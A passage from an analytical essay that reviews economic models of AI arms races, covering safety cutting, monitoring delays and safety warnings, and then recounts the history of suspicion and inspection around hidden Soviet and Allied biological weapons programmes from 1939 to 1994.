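Decisiveness therefore determines whether a state gains by reducing safety. Suppose two equally capable states have enmity of 0.9 and the first chooses complete safety. If the second does the same, it wins half the time and its expected payoff is 0.55. If it cuts its safety to 0.8, it gains a lead of 0.2, but a fifth of its victories will end in disaster. When m is 1, this lowers its expected payoff to 0.48, so it chooses complete safety. When m is 10, its expected payoff rises to 0.72. The first state then has the same incentive to reduce safety, and both end up well below complete safety.

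Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a research effort, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the path becomes clear. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was feasible, and American spending rose sharply. The United States later tested the bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues' calculations had found improbable. The example fits the theory, but by 1942 the United States was also at war and afraid of a German bomb, so the example can't show how much of the change was due to decisiveness.

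### When knowing a rival's progress helps

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. When capability is unknown, each state knows neither its own capability nor its rival's. When capability is private, each state knows only its own. When it is public, each state knows both.

When capability is private, strong states choose more safety because they expect to win anyway. Weak states cut corners on safety in the hope of winning, even against a rival so far ahead that they have little chance. When capability is public, a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble, but two states that are almost level will both cut safety sharply.

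The danger of a near tie is easiest to see in a race that the better performer always wins. The laggard will cut its safety until winning is worth no more to it than letting the leader win, which happens when its safety is (1 − η) times the leader's, where η is enmity. The leader stays ahead only if its safety exceeds the laggard's by no more than its lead in capability, Δ. The leader's safety is therefore Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.9 lets the leader be completely safe, a lead of 0.45 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 leaves a 90% chance.

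If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 3 and enmity is again 0.9, the formulas give an average disaster risk in a perfectly decisive race of 27% when capabilities are public and 13% when they are private. Secrecy halves the risk because near ties, which are dangerous under openness, are more common than races between two weak states, which are dangerous under secrecy.

Openness becomes safer than secrecy when luck plays a larger part. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, openness is safer when the decisiveness parameter m is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. As races become less decisive, close rivals who can see each other's progress gain less from cutting corners and quickly become more careful, while states that can't see their rivals' progress adjust more slowly. On this account, openness usually lowers the risk, especially early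 in research, but can raise it near the finish. If a state stops publishing early, its rival may keep taking risks in a race it would otherwise have given up as hopeless.

The unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one, because a state that can't judge its own position doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. Few governments know so little about their own programmes, so the unknown case is more useful as a benchmark than as a policy option.

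*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deploying risky technologies, also finds that close and hostile rivals are the most dangerous. In the model, a laggard that is very hostile and close to the leader's level gambles on a risky technology, while a weaker or less hostile laggard waits until it catches up. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can do less good than expected, because states respond by taking more risks with it.

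Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model how states choose what to reveal, which is an important part of the problem. In their model, the information is given and both states know how decisive the race is. They suggest that a state might cut corners if it thought its rival believed the race to be decisive, even if it disagreed.

### Stopping when the rival may not notice

States in that model choose their level of safety once. In a longer race, each side must also decide when to stop, and may be unable to tell whether the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem for two companies. Each advances at a constant speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either company continues, a disaster could end both companies' profits. Once the danger is large relative to the profits from advancing,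 each would stop if the other did, but neither wants to stop alone.

If each company sees at once when the other stops, they avoid an endless race. The race ends no later than the point at which a company would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, a company that stops loses ground while its rival continues, and it is still exposed to the disaster. A company that has heard nothing also cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

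In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% per period, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and future profits are discounted at 10%. If the race continues, a disaster arrives after one period on average. Racing forever is then worth 1.2 times current profit per period to each company, and stopping together is worth 10 times. The table shows the value of two other plans, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

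| Average delay before a stop is noticed | Stopping first, if the rival stops when it notices | Racing on until it is clear that the rival has stopped, if it already has |
|---|---|---|
| Never noticed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 periods | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 15 periods | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 periods | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 period | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Noticed at once | 10 | 10 |

If the average delay is longer than 15 periods, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. Each company can then keep racing because the other does, until disaster strikes. They can also both stop, which is stable too if each expects the other to stop. With a shorter delay, the companies always stop eventually, and when detection is fast, they overshoot the safe stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

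An average detection delay of fifteen periods is a generous limit when a disaster takes one period on average to occur, but the limit depends heavily on the disaster rate and on how much the companies discount the future. If the disaster rate were 0.6 per period instead of 1 and the companies discounted the future at 30%, endless racing would become self-sustaining at an average delay of only 2.3 periods. Preventing endless racing therefore requires faster detection when the technology is less dangerous or the companies are less patient.

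The last column of the table shows how faster detection can also do harm, by reducing what a company loses if it keeps racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. A company whose rival has just stopped would do best to stop as well, for a value of 10. Waiting for proof reduces that value by 6.2 if the average delay is five periods, but by only 3.1 if it is one period.

### Rivals that may never stop

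Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company thinks its rival might never stop racing. A company that stops against such a rival gets a payoff of 0.7, when it could have had 1.2 by racing, so it becomes attractive to keep racing until it has proof.

What happens depends on how much the companies trust each other:

- If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, even if both would in fact have been willing to stop.
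- If trust is moderate, they may both stop immediately or both race forever, depending on what each expects.
- If trust is high, racing forever becomes unlikely between two companies that are willing to stop, and the upper limit on its probability falls quickly as trust grows.

In the same example, suppose each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 periods on average to arrive, the companies can still both stop at the start. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race to disaster, because proof comes soon enough to make waiting tempting but too late to make stopping first worthwhile. If it takes less than 0.6 periods, stopping first is worthwhile and trust counts as high.

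This argument against monitoring is limited because it applies only to rivals who hardly trust each other. In the example, faster detection does harm only if each company thinks there is a chance of about 7% to 12% that its rival is willing to stop. Above that range, faster detection helps. Below about 5%, no speed of detection prevents the race. The range would differ with other numbers.

*Racing to Ruin* treats stopping as permanent, although a laboratory or a government could restart. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow companies to slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster can happen only when the more advanced company gets ahead of it. The companies can race or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is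 high, and either can be stable in between. Racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can.

In this second model, hiding progress makes restraint harder. If a rival can see a company's internal systems only once the company deploys them, the company can break away from a pacing arrangement and build a lead before the rival responds. A longer delay before the rival responds allows a larger lead and makes breaking away more tempting.

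### When a safety warning gives away progress

Companies also decide what to disclose, and a rival can learn from a warning about a danger how advanced the sender is. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses this disclosure as an example because rivals learned from it both that the danger was real and that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such vulnerabilities.

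OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI expanded its own programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity capabilities. But that programme had been running since February, and Ding cautions that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published a summary of benchmark results, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone. There is better evidence that companies react to news of a rival's success. OpenAI has reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

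In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a danger can warn the public or stay silent. Defenders act on a warning, which makes an accident less likely. A rival laboratory also sees the warning and decides whether to speed up. The warning proves that the danger exists but does not directly show how advanced the sender is. However, advanced projects find dangers more often, so the rival can infer that the sender is more likely to be advanced.

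In Ding's numerical example, the rival initially puts the chance that the sender is advanced at 22%, and keeps to its planned pace. If it speeds up, it gains 10 if the sender is advanced and nothing otherwise, but loses 6 either way once the danger is confirmed. After a confirmed danger, it therefore benefits from speeding up only if the chance that the sender is advanced is above 60%. Among laboratories that have found a danger, 70% are advanced. If every laboratory reported what it found, the rival would therefore always speed up after a warning, even though the warning showed that doing so was riskier than it had thought.

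Advanced laboratories have more to lose from being chased, so they are more likely to hide a danger they find. In the example, 18% of the advanced laboratories that find a danger report it, compared with 28% of the others. Their silence lowers the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories from 70% to 60%. At that share, the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings. If it always sped up, more of the advanced laboratories would stay silent and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile.

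Rewarding laboratories for reporting can backfire. With a larger reward, a third of the advanced laboratories and half of the others report, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could warn. Without such rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model. The laboratory that sends the warning is exposed to the accident too, so it would take on the burden of reporting only if the protection outweighed the danger from a faster rival.

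A confidential channel to defenders works much better. When Ding adds one to the example with the smaller reward, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, and about 31% of advanced laboratories report, either publicly or confidentially. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much. These results assume that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and the effect would reverse.

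### Whether racing defeats itself

Secrecy can make a race worse only if openness would have led to restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that openness could lead to restraint even in a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing self-defeating.

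If the first state to finish would gain a very large advantage, its rival has reason to attack before then. A state that lost control of its AI system would face something stronger than any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and should race only if it expects the other to, as in Jervis's Stag Hunt.

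Katzke and Futerman don't think secrecy would help a state racing to build superintelligence. They expect a rival to notice the project from its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. The rival could then keep up by stealing the research, but may attack if its spies can't get it.

They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build one. The argument for restraint therefore works only if holding back makes the rival less likely to proceed and each side can see enough to believe that.

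Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give an exact condition for racing to be the best choice whatever the rival does. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the normal pace against an accelerating rival wins with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating is always the best choice if

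(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 2. When c is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate even though they would be better off if neither did. When c is more than 2, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

The RAND model assumes that the countries share the same information, but its payoffs also show how doubt about a rival would affect a country's choice. A country gains 2 by accelerating if its rival is accelerating too, because the catastrophe risk exists anyway. If its rival is holding back, accelerating creates that risk, so the country gains 2 but loses c. It should therefore hold back only if c multiplied by the probability that its rival is holding back is more than 2. It has to be more than 50% sure of its rival if c is 4, but only more than 10% sure if c is 20. Secrecy makes no difference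 when c is below 2, since the countries would race even with full information. It matters most when c is slightly above 2, because a small loss of confidence can then start a race.

Countries may also keep showing restraint because each expects the other to retaliate if it stops. Abraham and colleagues show this for a repeated version of the game, but point out that the threat works only if countries can detect a breach.

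*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, the players are already racing, and each assumes that the other will continue. If waiting does not protect a player from its rival's mistakes, the harm from a catastrophe is the same whether or not it waits, so that harm does not affect its decision. This matches the RAND example when the chance that the rival is holding back is zero. Tan finds that a larger catastrophe widens what he calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which players deploy the technology even though they expect to be worse off. He proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize, which would reduce the gain from being first.

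*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also describes a race that neither side can leave, but this result follows from how the paper defines security. It defines each economy's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. An economy that pauses alone loses by definition, because the formula gives no weight to avoiding a disaster.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that pausing can nevertheless be in a state's own interest. In their model, a state that pauses may still win, and its win would be safe, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of catastrophe. Pausing therefore reduces the danger even when the rival races. They express the harm from losing control of superintelligence as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win.

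For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology, the model's formulas give two cost thresholds. Above about 0.8, each state should pause as long as the other does, and above about 2.2, each should pause even if the other races. With less uncertainty, the thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9, because a racing state is surer that speed will bring victory. A capability gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

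A government that thought losing control could mean extinction would presumably put the cost far above 2.2. Tan and Roussel and colleagues therefore disagree mainly about whether one side's caution makes a catastrophe less likely, and less about how bad it would be. Tan's reasoning is hard to refute if the less careful state always wins the race. But a large enough potential catastrophe does deter racing if a careful state has a fair chance of winning, or if its restraint leads the other to hold back. Roussel and colleagues' "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, because one of the pausing states still wins.

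Their model also leaves out hidden progress. They conjecture that more uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause easier to sustain. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results support this only for highly decisive races. In less decisive ones, hiding capabilities makes states less careful.

### Applying models of companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh's two models, like Ding's, are about companies, while the others are mainly about states or national economies. Fudenberg and Koh say theirs may also apply to competition between the United States and China, but several conditions would have to hold.

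For *Racing to Ruin* to apply to states, a state would have to be able to stop first and survive. In the paper's model, the company that stops first loses profits gradually until its rival notices. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage before noticing would see stopping first as far more dangerous, and would need much faster detection or much more trust.

Those in charge would also have to care about the disaster. The companies count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies also cared about harm to society. Governments have more reason to care about such harm, but only if their leaders believe the danger is real.

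States also have options that companies lack. They can sabotage or attack a rival's programme, which may deter a secret breakaway but gives states that have stopped their own programmes a new reason to fear being behind. They can also try to reassure each other in the ways Patell and Guest examine. A government's promise to stop means little unless it controls the laboratories within its borders, which Abraham and colleagues assume it does.

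Ding's model would apply if a government could prove a danger without revealing how it was discovered, and if that government gained from other countries' precautions. Software vulnerabilities fit fairly well, since a patch protects users everywhere. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both American companies, so the Mythos Preview disclosure is weak evidence of how a foreign government would respond. Biological weapons fit less well, because a state that discovered a danger through a banned programme would have a reason to stay silent that the companies in the model don't have, which is that explaining its warning would reveal its treaty violation.

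## How states responded to hidden biological weapons programmes, 1939 to 1994

Biological weapons are a hard test for models of suspicion because governments have both badly overestimated and badly underestimated rivals' programmes. Britain and its allies armed against a German programme that barely existed. Decades later, Western governments were slow to grasp the size of a Soviet programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

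### The German programme that the Allies feared

In the 1930s other governments could not tell whether Germany's rearmament included biological weapons, and some of the evidence that alarmed them was poor. In 1934 the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed published papers that he said described secret German trials with harmless bacteria in the Paris Métro. Historians doubt that the papers were genuine. In Canada, Frederick Banting, the co-discoverer of insulin, pressed his government to prepare for germ warfare.

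Britain started a programme in 1937, and Canada began to consider one soon afterwards. The United States took up the idea in 1942 and acted on it in 1943, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The British inspector David Kelly, who later visited the American plant at Vigo, Indiana, records in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that by the end of the war it could produce anthrax on a large scale and fill weapons with it. This was arms racing, although Germany was not the only reason for it. Japan, unlike Germany, had a large programme.

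Allied investigators who reached Germany in 1945 found little evidence of a biological weapons programme. Zilinskas lists Germany among the countries that had no offensive programme and, at most, rudimentary defences. Hitler had forbidden offensive work. Historians have since found signs of offensive research at an SS institute that studied insects, but nothing on the scale the Allies had feared.

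Germany had better grounds for suspecting the Soviet Union. In 1938 the Soviet defence commissar announced that his country was "fully prepared" to use germ weapons if an enemy used them first. After Germany invaded in 1941, two German intelligence officers collected accounts from prisoners who had worked in Soviet military facilities. One officer, Heinrich Kliewe, listed seven institutes that he believed were doing offensive work. Some of the prisoners' information was wrong, but Zilinskas thinks much of it was worthwhile. Yet Germany built no offensive programme in response, whereas the Allies armed on weak evidence. This suggests that the leaders' own views of the weapon mattered at least as much as what they knew about the enemy.

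The Allies continued their biological weapons programmes after they no longer feared Germany. In 1946 two advisers told President Truman that the United States had to be ready to fight the Soviet Union with atomic and biological weapons. The historian Milton Leitenberg quotes their memo in lecture slides published by CISSM, the University of Maryland's centre for security studies.

Soviet leaders learned of the joint American, British and Canadian work soon after the war, and Zilinskas thinks they may have expanded their own programme partly to match it. A mistaken belief about Germany may thus have helped to enlarge the Soviet programme, which had begun in 1928, when no other country except possibly France had one.

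American openness may also have contributed to the growth of the Soviet programme. Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the wartime American programme, published an article and a book on biological warfare in the late 1940s. Some former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that these publications did more than anything else to persuade their government to expand its programme in the 1950s.

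### Soviet suspicion after America disarmed

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. It no longer had an offensive programme, but it could not easily prove that. In August 1972 American officials showed the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three colleagues around former weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research. Petrovsky complained about the "superficiality" of the visit.

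The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. The usual explanation was that the work had moved to universities and private companies, a claim that touring a former army laboratory could not disprove.

It is harder to know what Soviet leaders believed. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have seen reports that the American programme had closed. But military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, and the generals used its figures to win money for weapons. The Soviet leaders' public accusations are also poor evidence of their beliefs. From 1949 Moscow repeatedly accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War. In his written evidence to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) calls every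 one of these charges a fabrication.

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the BWC. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it ran 40 to 50 facilities, and several more plants stood ready to start production if war approached. Outsiders were told that the institutes did civilian research, and many employees were told that the secret part of the work was defensive. At one institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 had the clearance to know that it was offensive.

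Fear of the United States was only one of the reasons for the expansion. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. Colleagues credited him with saying that the leadership would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He may never have said it, but most of the former weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered him the most influential advocate of the new programme. His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, which some senior officers then wanted to close as useless. A claim that the Americans were secretly applying genetic engineering to weapons would have helped both men win support, whether or not they believed it.

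American intelligence may have helped the Soviet officials who wanted to expand their country's biological weapons programme, though they didn't need the help. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Moscow about American chemical and biological work. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, they added the false message that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year, shortly before the Soviet decision to expand.

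Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, summarised by FAS, treated the deception's effect as uncertain. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress he thought it had not affected the decision. None of the people he interviewed had heard of the deception, and the Central Committee papers available to him do not mention it.

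His conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, around fifteen years after the decision, and most of the scientists lacked the clearance to know how leaders reached it. The military's records remain closed.

Even if those records showed what Soviet leaders believed, they might not explain why the leaders acted. The leaders may have wanted to keep up with Americans they thought were cheating, or to gain a weapon they thought the Americans had given up. Leitenberg lists the second opportunity among the likely motives. The build-up is therefore weak evidence that fear drove it, because both a frightened state and an expansionist one, in Jervis's terms, would have built Biopreparat.

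### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April and May 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. It killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The authorities concealed its source, a military biological facility known as Compound 19.

American analysts did not see the significance of the event until British and West German newspapers reported a disaster. They then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring, and found evidence of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. This account comes from *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of documents for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

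By March 1980 most American agencies saw a "high probability" that Compound 19 still had an active weapons programme. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* based this partly on the number of victims, which implied more anthrax than peaceful work would need. It also noted that Soviet officials usually announced natural epidemics but had not announced this outbreak. Their silence was informative because it broke with that practice. The State Department dissented in part. It accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

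The United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation and raised the matter at the BWC review conference in Geneva. On 20 March the Soviet foreign ministry replied that the outbreak was natural and unrelated to the treaty. It added that the American question seemed designed to cast doubt on the treaty itself, according to the State Department's *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident*. The official Soviet explanation was that people had caught the disease from infected meat. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reports that an American spokesman first called this "plausible", before senior officials said they were not satisfied. The Soviet news agency TASS accused the United States of inventing the affair as an excuse to stockpile biological weapons.

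Britain was cautious in public. Douglas Hurd, then a junior foreign minister, told Parliament in April 1980 that some features of the reports "remain puzzling" and that Britain supported American efforts to learn more (Hansard, 1980). In October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, repeated his government's position in a note to the American secretary of state. *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* quotes the note.

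The dispute continued for years. Leitenberg counts six or seven formal American protests under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Soviet diplomats responded by complaining that the Americans were harming the treaty or destroying détente. In 1988 Moscow supplied a report of two and a half pages, according to a State Department cable (1988). When the Americans asked for more, a Soviet official handed over a longer paper, requested information about American defensive laboratories and complained that Washington was late with its own declarations, according to a State Department cable from that August. The State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989) shows that the Americans answered Soviet questions the following May, nine years into the dispute.

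The accident changed the programme more than the protests did. Soviet officials closed the production plant at Sverdlovsk and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Western governments imposed no penalty specifically for the outbreak. They were unsure what had happened, and the United States had already used its most obvious sanctions, such as a grain embargo, in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

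The American suspicion was correct. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, and that livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, which an airborne release would explain but tainted meat would not. The evidence came from survivor interviews and health records, which foreign researchers could not have collected in 1980.

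### A defector and a private protest

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British intelligence already suspected a large offensive programme but lacked detail. In Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis, a member of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, says that his "heart sank" when he read the first report from Pasechnik. The report implied that the weapons were strategic, meaning that they could decide the outcome of a whole war. Kelly says that the two governments had collected a great deal of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but that their most senior policymakers paid attention only after the defection.

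The American and British governments waited months before raising the programme with Soviet leaders. President Bush did not mention it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Malta in December 1989. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow, saying they had information about a large secret programme. (Some accounts place the protest in March or April, but notes taken by a Soviet deputy foreign minister support the May date.) Three days later Secretary of State James Baker gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the subject during a car journey with only two interpreters present. Bush spoke to Gorbachev privately at Camp David on 2 June. Margaret Thatcher's officials prepared a briefing on biological weapons for her visit to Moscow a few days later. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Prime Minister's visit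 to the Soviet Union, June 1990* (2016) lists the briefing among the released papers.

Leitenberg counts up to fifteen such approaches between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze denied everything. Leitenberg's slides suggest the British took a tougher line than the Americans. If the Soviet records are accurate, Bush weakened his message by saying he was not sure the accusation was true.

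*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes Soviet documents that show how officials argued over what to admit. On 5 January 1990, after the defection but before the protest, the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans and telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident at the military site and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's repeated statements that it had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

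Yazov's second argument was that earlier lies had made disclosure more damaging, because it would now expose the lies as well as the weapons. The models of secrecy leave this out.

The day after the joint protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme, which claimed that the Americans had one too. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role before that date unclear. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal while he was denying it to Bush and Thatcher, but adds that the military habitually lied to him about it. When a Biopreparat official, Kanatjan Alibekov, brought the foreign ministry a draft reply to the protest, Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov reportedly told him that nothing in the draft was true. In August, Shevardnadze was still telling Baker, "We have no biological weapons."

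Soviet leaders began preparing for scrutiny well before anyone protested. In November 1986 the Politburo was discussing the destruction of its biological stockpiles because it expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors into the country. The defence ministry and Biopreparat secured several delays, and destruction seems to have started only in late 1989. Advanced research continued throughout. The prospect of inspection led the state to destroy the most incriminating evidence while keeping the ability to make more weapons.

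### Inspections and their breakdown

Gorbachev eventually invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat. By late 1990 his officials wanted visits to Western sites in return, and the negotiations gave the Soviets time to clean up. In January 1991 the visitors toured four institutes. Their hosts closed some areas on the pretext of quarantine, and senior officials contradicted laboratory staff who had admitted to working on smallpox. When Davis asked about dents in the steel door of a test chamber, a guide told him workmen had made them with a hammer while fitting the door.

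The team came home more suspicious, but without conclusive proof. The equipment it saw could also have had peaceful uses, so its observations were most informative when compared with Pasechnik's account. Alibekov, who had been on the Soviet side during the visits, defected in 1992 and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors.

Soviet experts visited four American sites in December 1991. They found derelict production equipment and storage bunkers from before 1969, but claimed that the United States was keeping a programme in reserve. Davis thought that the tour had convinced some of the visitors that the programme had ended. He suspects that others persuaded the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, that the Americans could restart it within months, which Davis calls nonsense. The inspection did not settle whether the programme was over, more than twenty years after Nixon's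 announcement.

In early 1992 Yeltsin told Western leaders privately that the Soviet government had lied about the programme. He then admitted it in public, under American pressure according to Leitenberg, and in April he ordered it to end. He also promised to dismiss the officials who ran it, but never did. John Major's government, which had succeeded Thatcher's, continued the joint pressure. After another defector reported continuing violations, Hurd, now foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the American deputy secretary of state, protested again in August 1992.

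The result was the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992, in which Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with protection for commercial secrets. The three governments were also to work out further visits, exchanges of scientists and help in converting weapons plants. Western inspectors made four more visits in October 1993 and January 1994, one of them to an institute they had toured in 1991. At the three new sites they found signs of weapons work after 1975, when the BWC came into force, including large production lines in hardened buildings. But each round covered only four sites, and Russian officials defined a site by its legal ownership. They could therefore refuse inspectors entry to a neighbouring building with a different owner unless the inspectors gave up a visit elsewhere.

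Russia's return visits in early 1994 showed that innocent organisations resist inspection too. The drug company Pfizer feared that visits to two American sites would expose its commercial secrets, and agreed to them only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Russian inspectors also visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax. The company had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, and government advisers helped it show that it had done nothing illegal. Kelly believes that the American drug industry's anger over these visits contributed to Washington's rejection of a verification protocol for the BWC in 2001. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore also applied to the states making the accusations.

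The United States, Britain and Russia never agreed on access to Russia's military laboratories. In 1994 negotiators argued over rules for the visits, and the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past programmes. Russia's account that October fell well short of what they expected. The talks then faded, and a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 went unanswered. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for deliberately exhausting the process. Kelly blames Russian obstruction too, but also a general loss of will, because Western leaders had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed.

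Kelly still regards the effort as a considerable achievement. The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, led to the dismantling of some equipment, and encouraged Yeltsin's admission. Their effect on the programme itself is less clear, because Russia was running out of money at the same time and several institutes had turned to civilian work to survive.

### Why the West did not rearm or go public

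Neither the United States nor Britain resumed an offensive programme after Sverdlovsk or after Pasechnik's defection. The United States had publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty since 1984, but in 1990 the two governments kept their much stronger new evidence private. Three explanations are common, and they do not all apply to the same decisions.

| Explanation | No offensive programme after 1980 | No offensive programme after 1989 | Private protest in 1990 |
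|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons had little military value | Explains it | Explains it | Does not explain it |
| The BWC banned them | Explains it | Explains it | Does not explain it |
| The West wanted to protect Gorbachev and the nuclear talks | Cannot explain it before 1985 | May have contributed | Explains it |

Germ weapons arguably have little military value, because a country with nuclear weapons can already threaten terrible retaliation and having germ weapons does not protect anyone against an enemy's. Leitenberg also found that Soviet biological weapons could reach Europe and Alaska, but not the rest of the continental United States. That may help explain why the British pressed harder than the Americans.

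Davis says that the American programme was highly successful and that Nixon closed it for political reasons. He calls the belief that biological weapons didn't work a myth that made the West complacent. The Soviet experience also fits poorly with the view that the American programme ended because of doubts about the weapons' military value. Some Soviet officers in the late 1960s thought, much as the Americans did, that nuclear weapons had made germ weapons pointless, but their government expanded its programme anyway. Such doubts could end the American programme, which the president wanted to close, but not the Soviet one, which a general and a leading scientist both wanted to expand.

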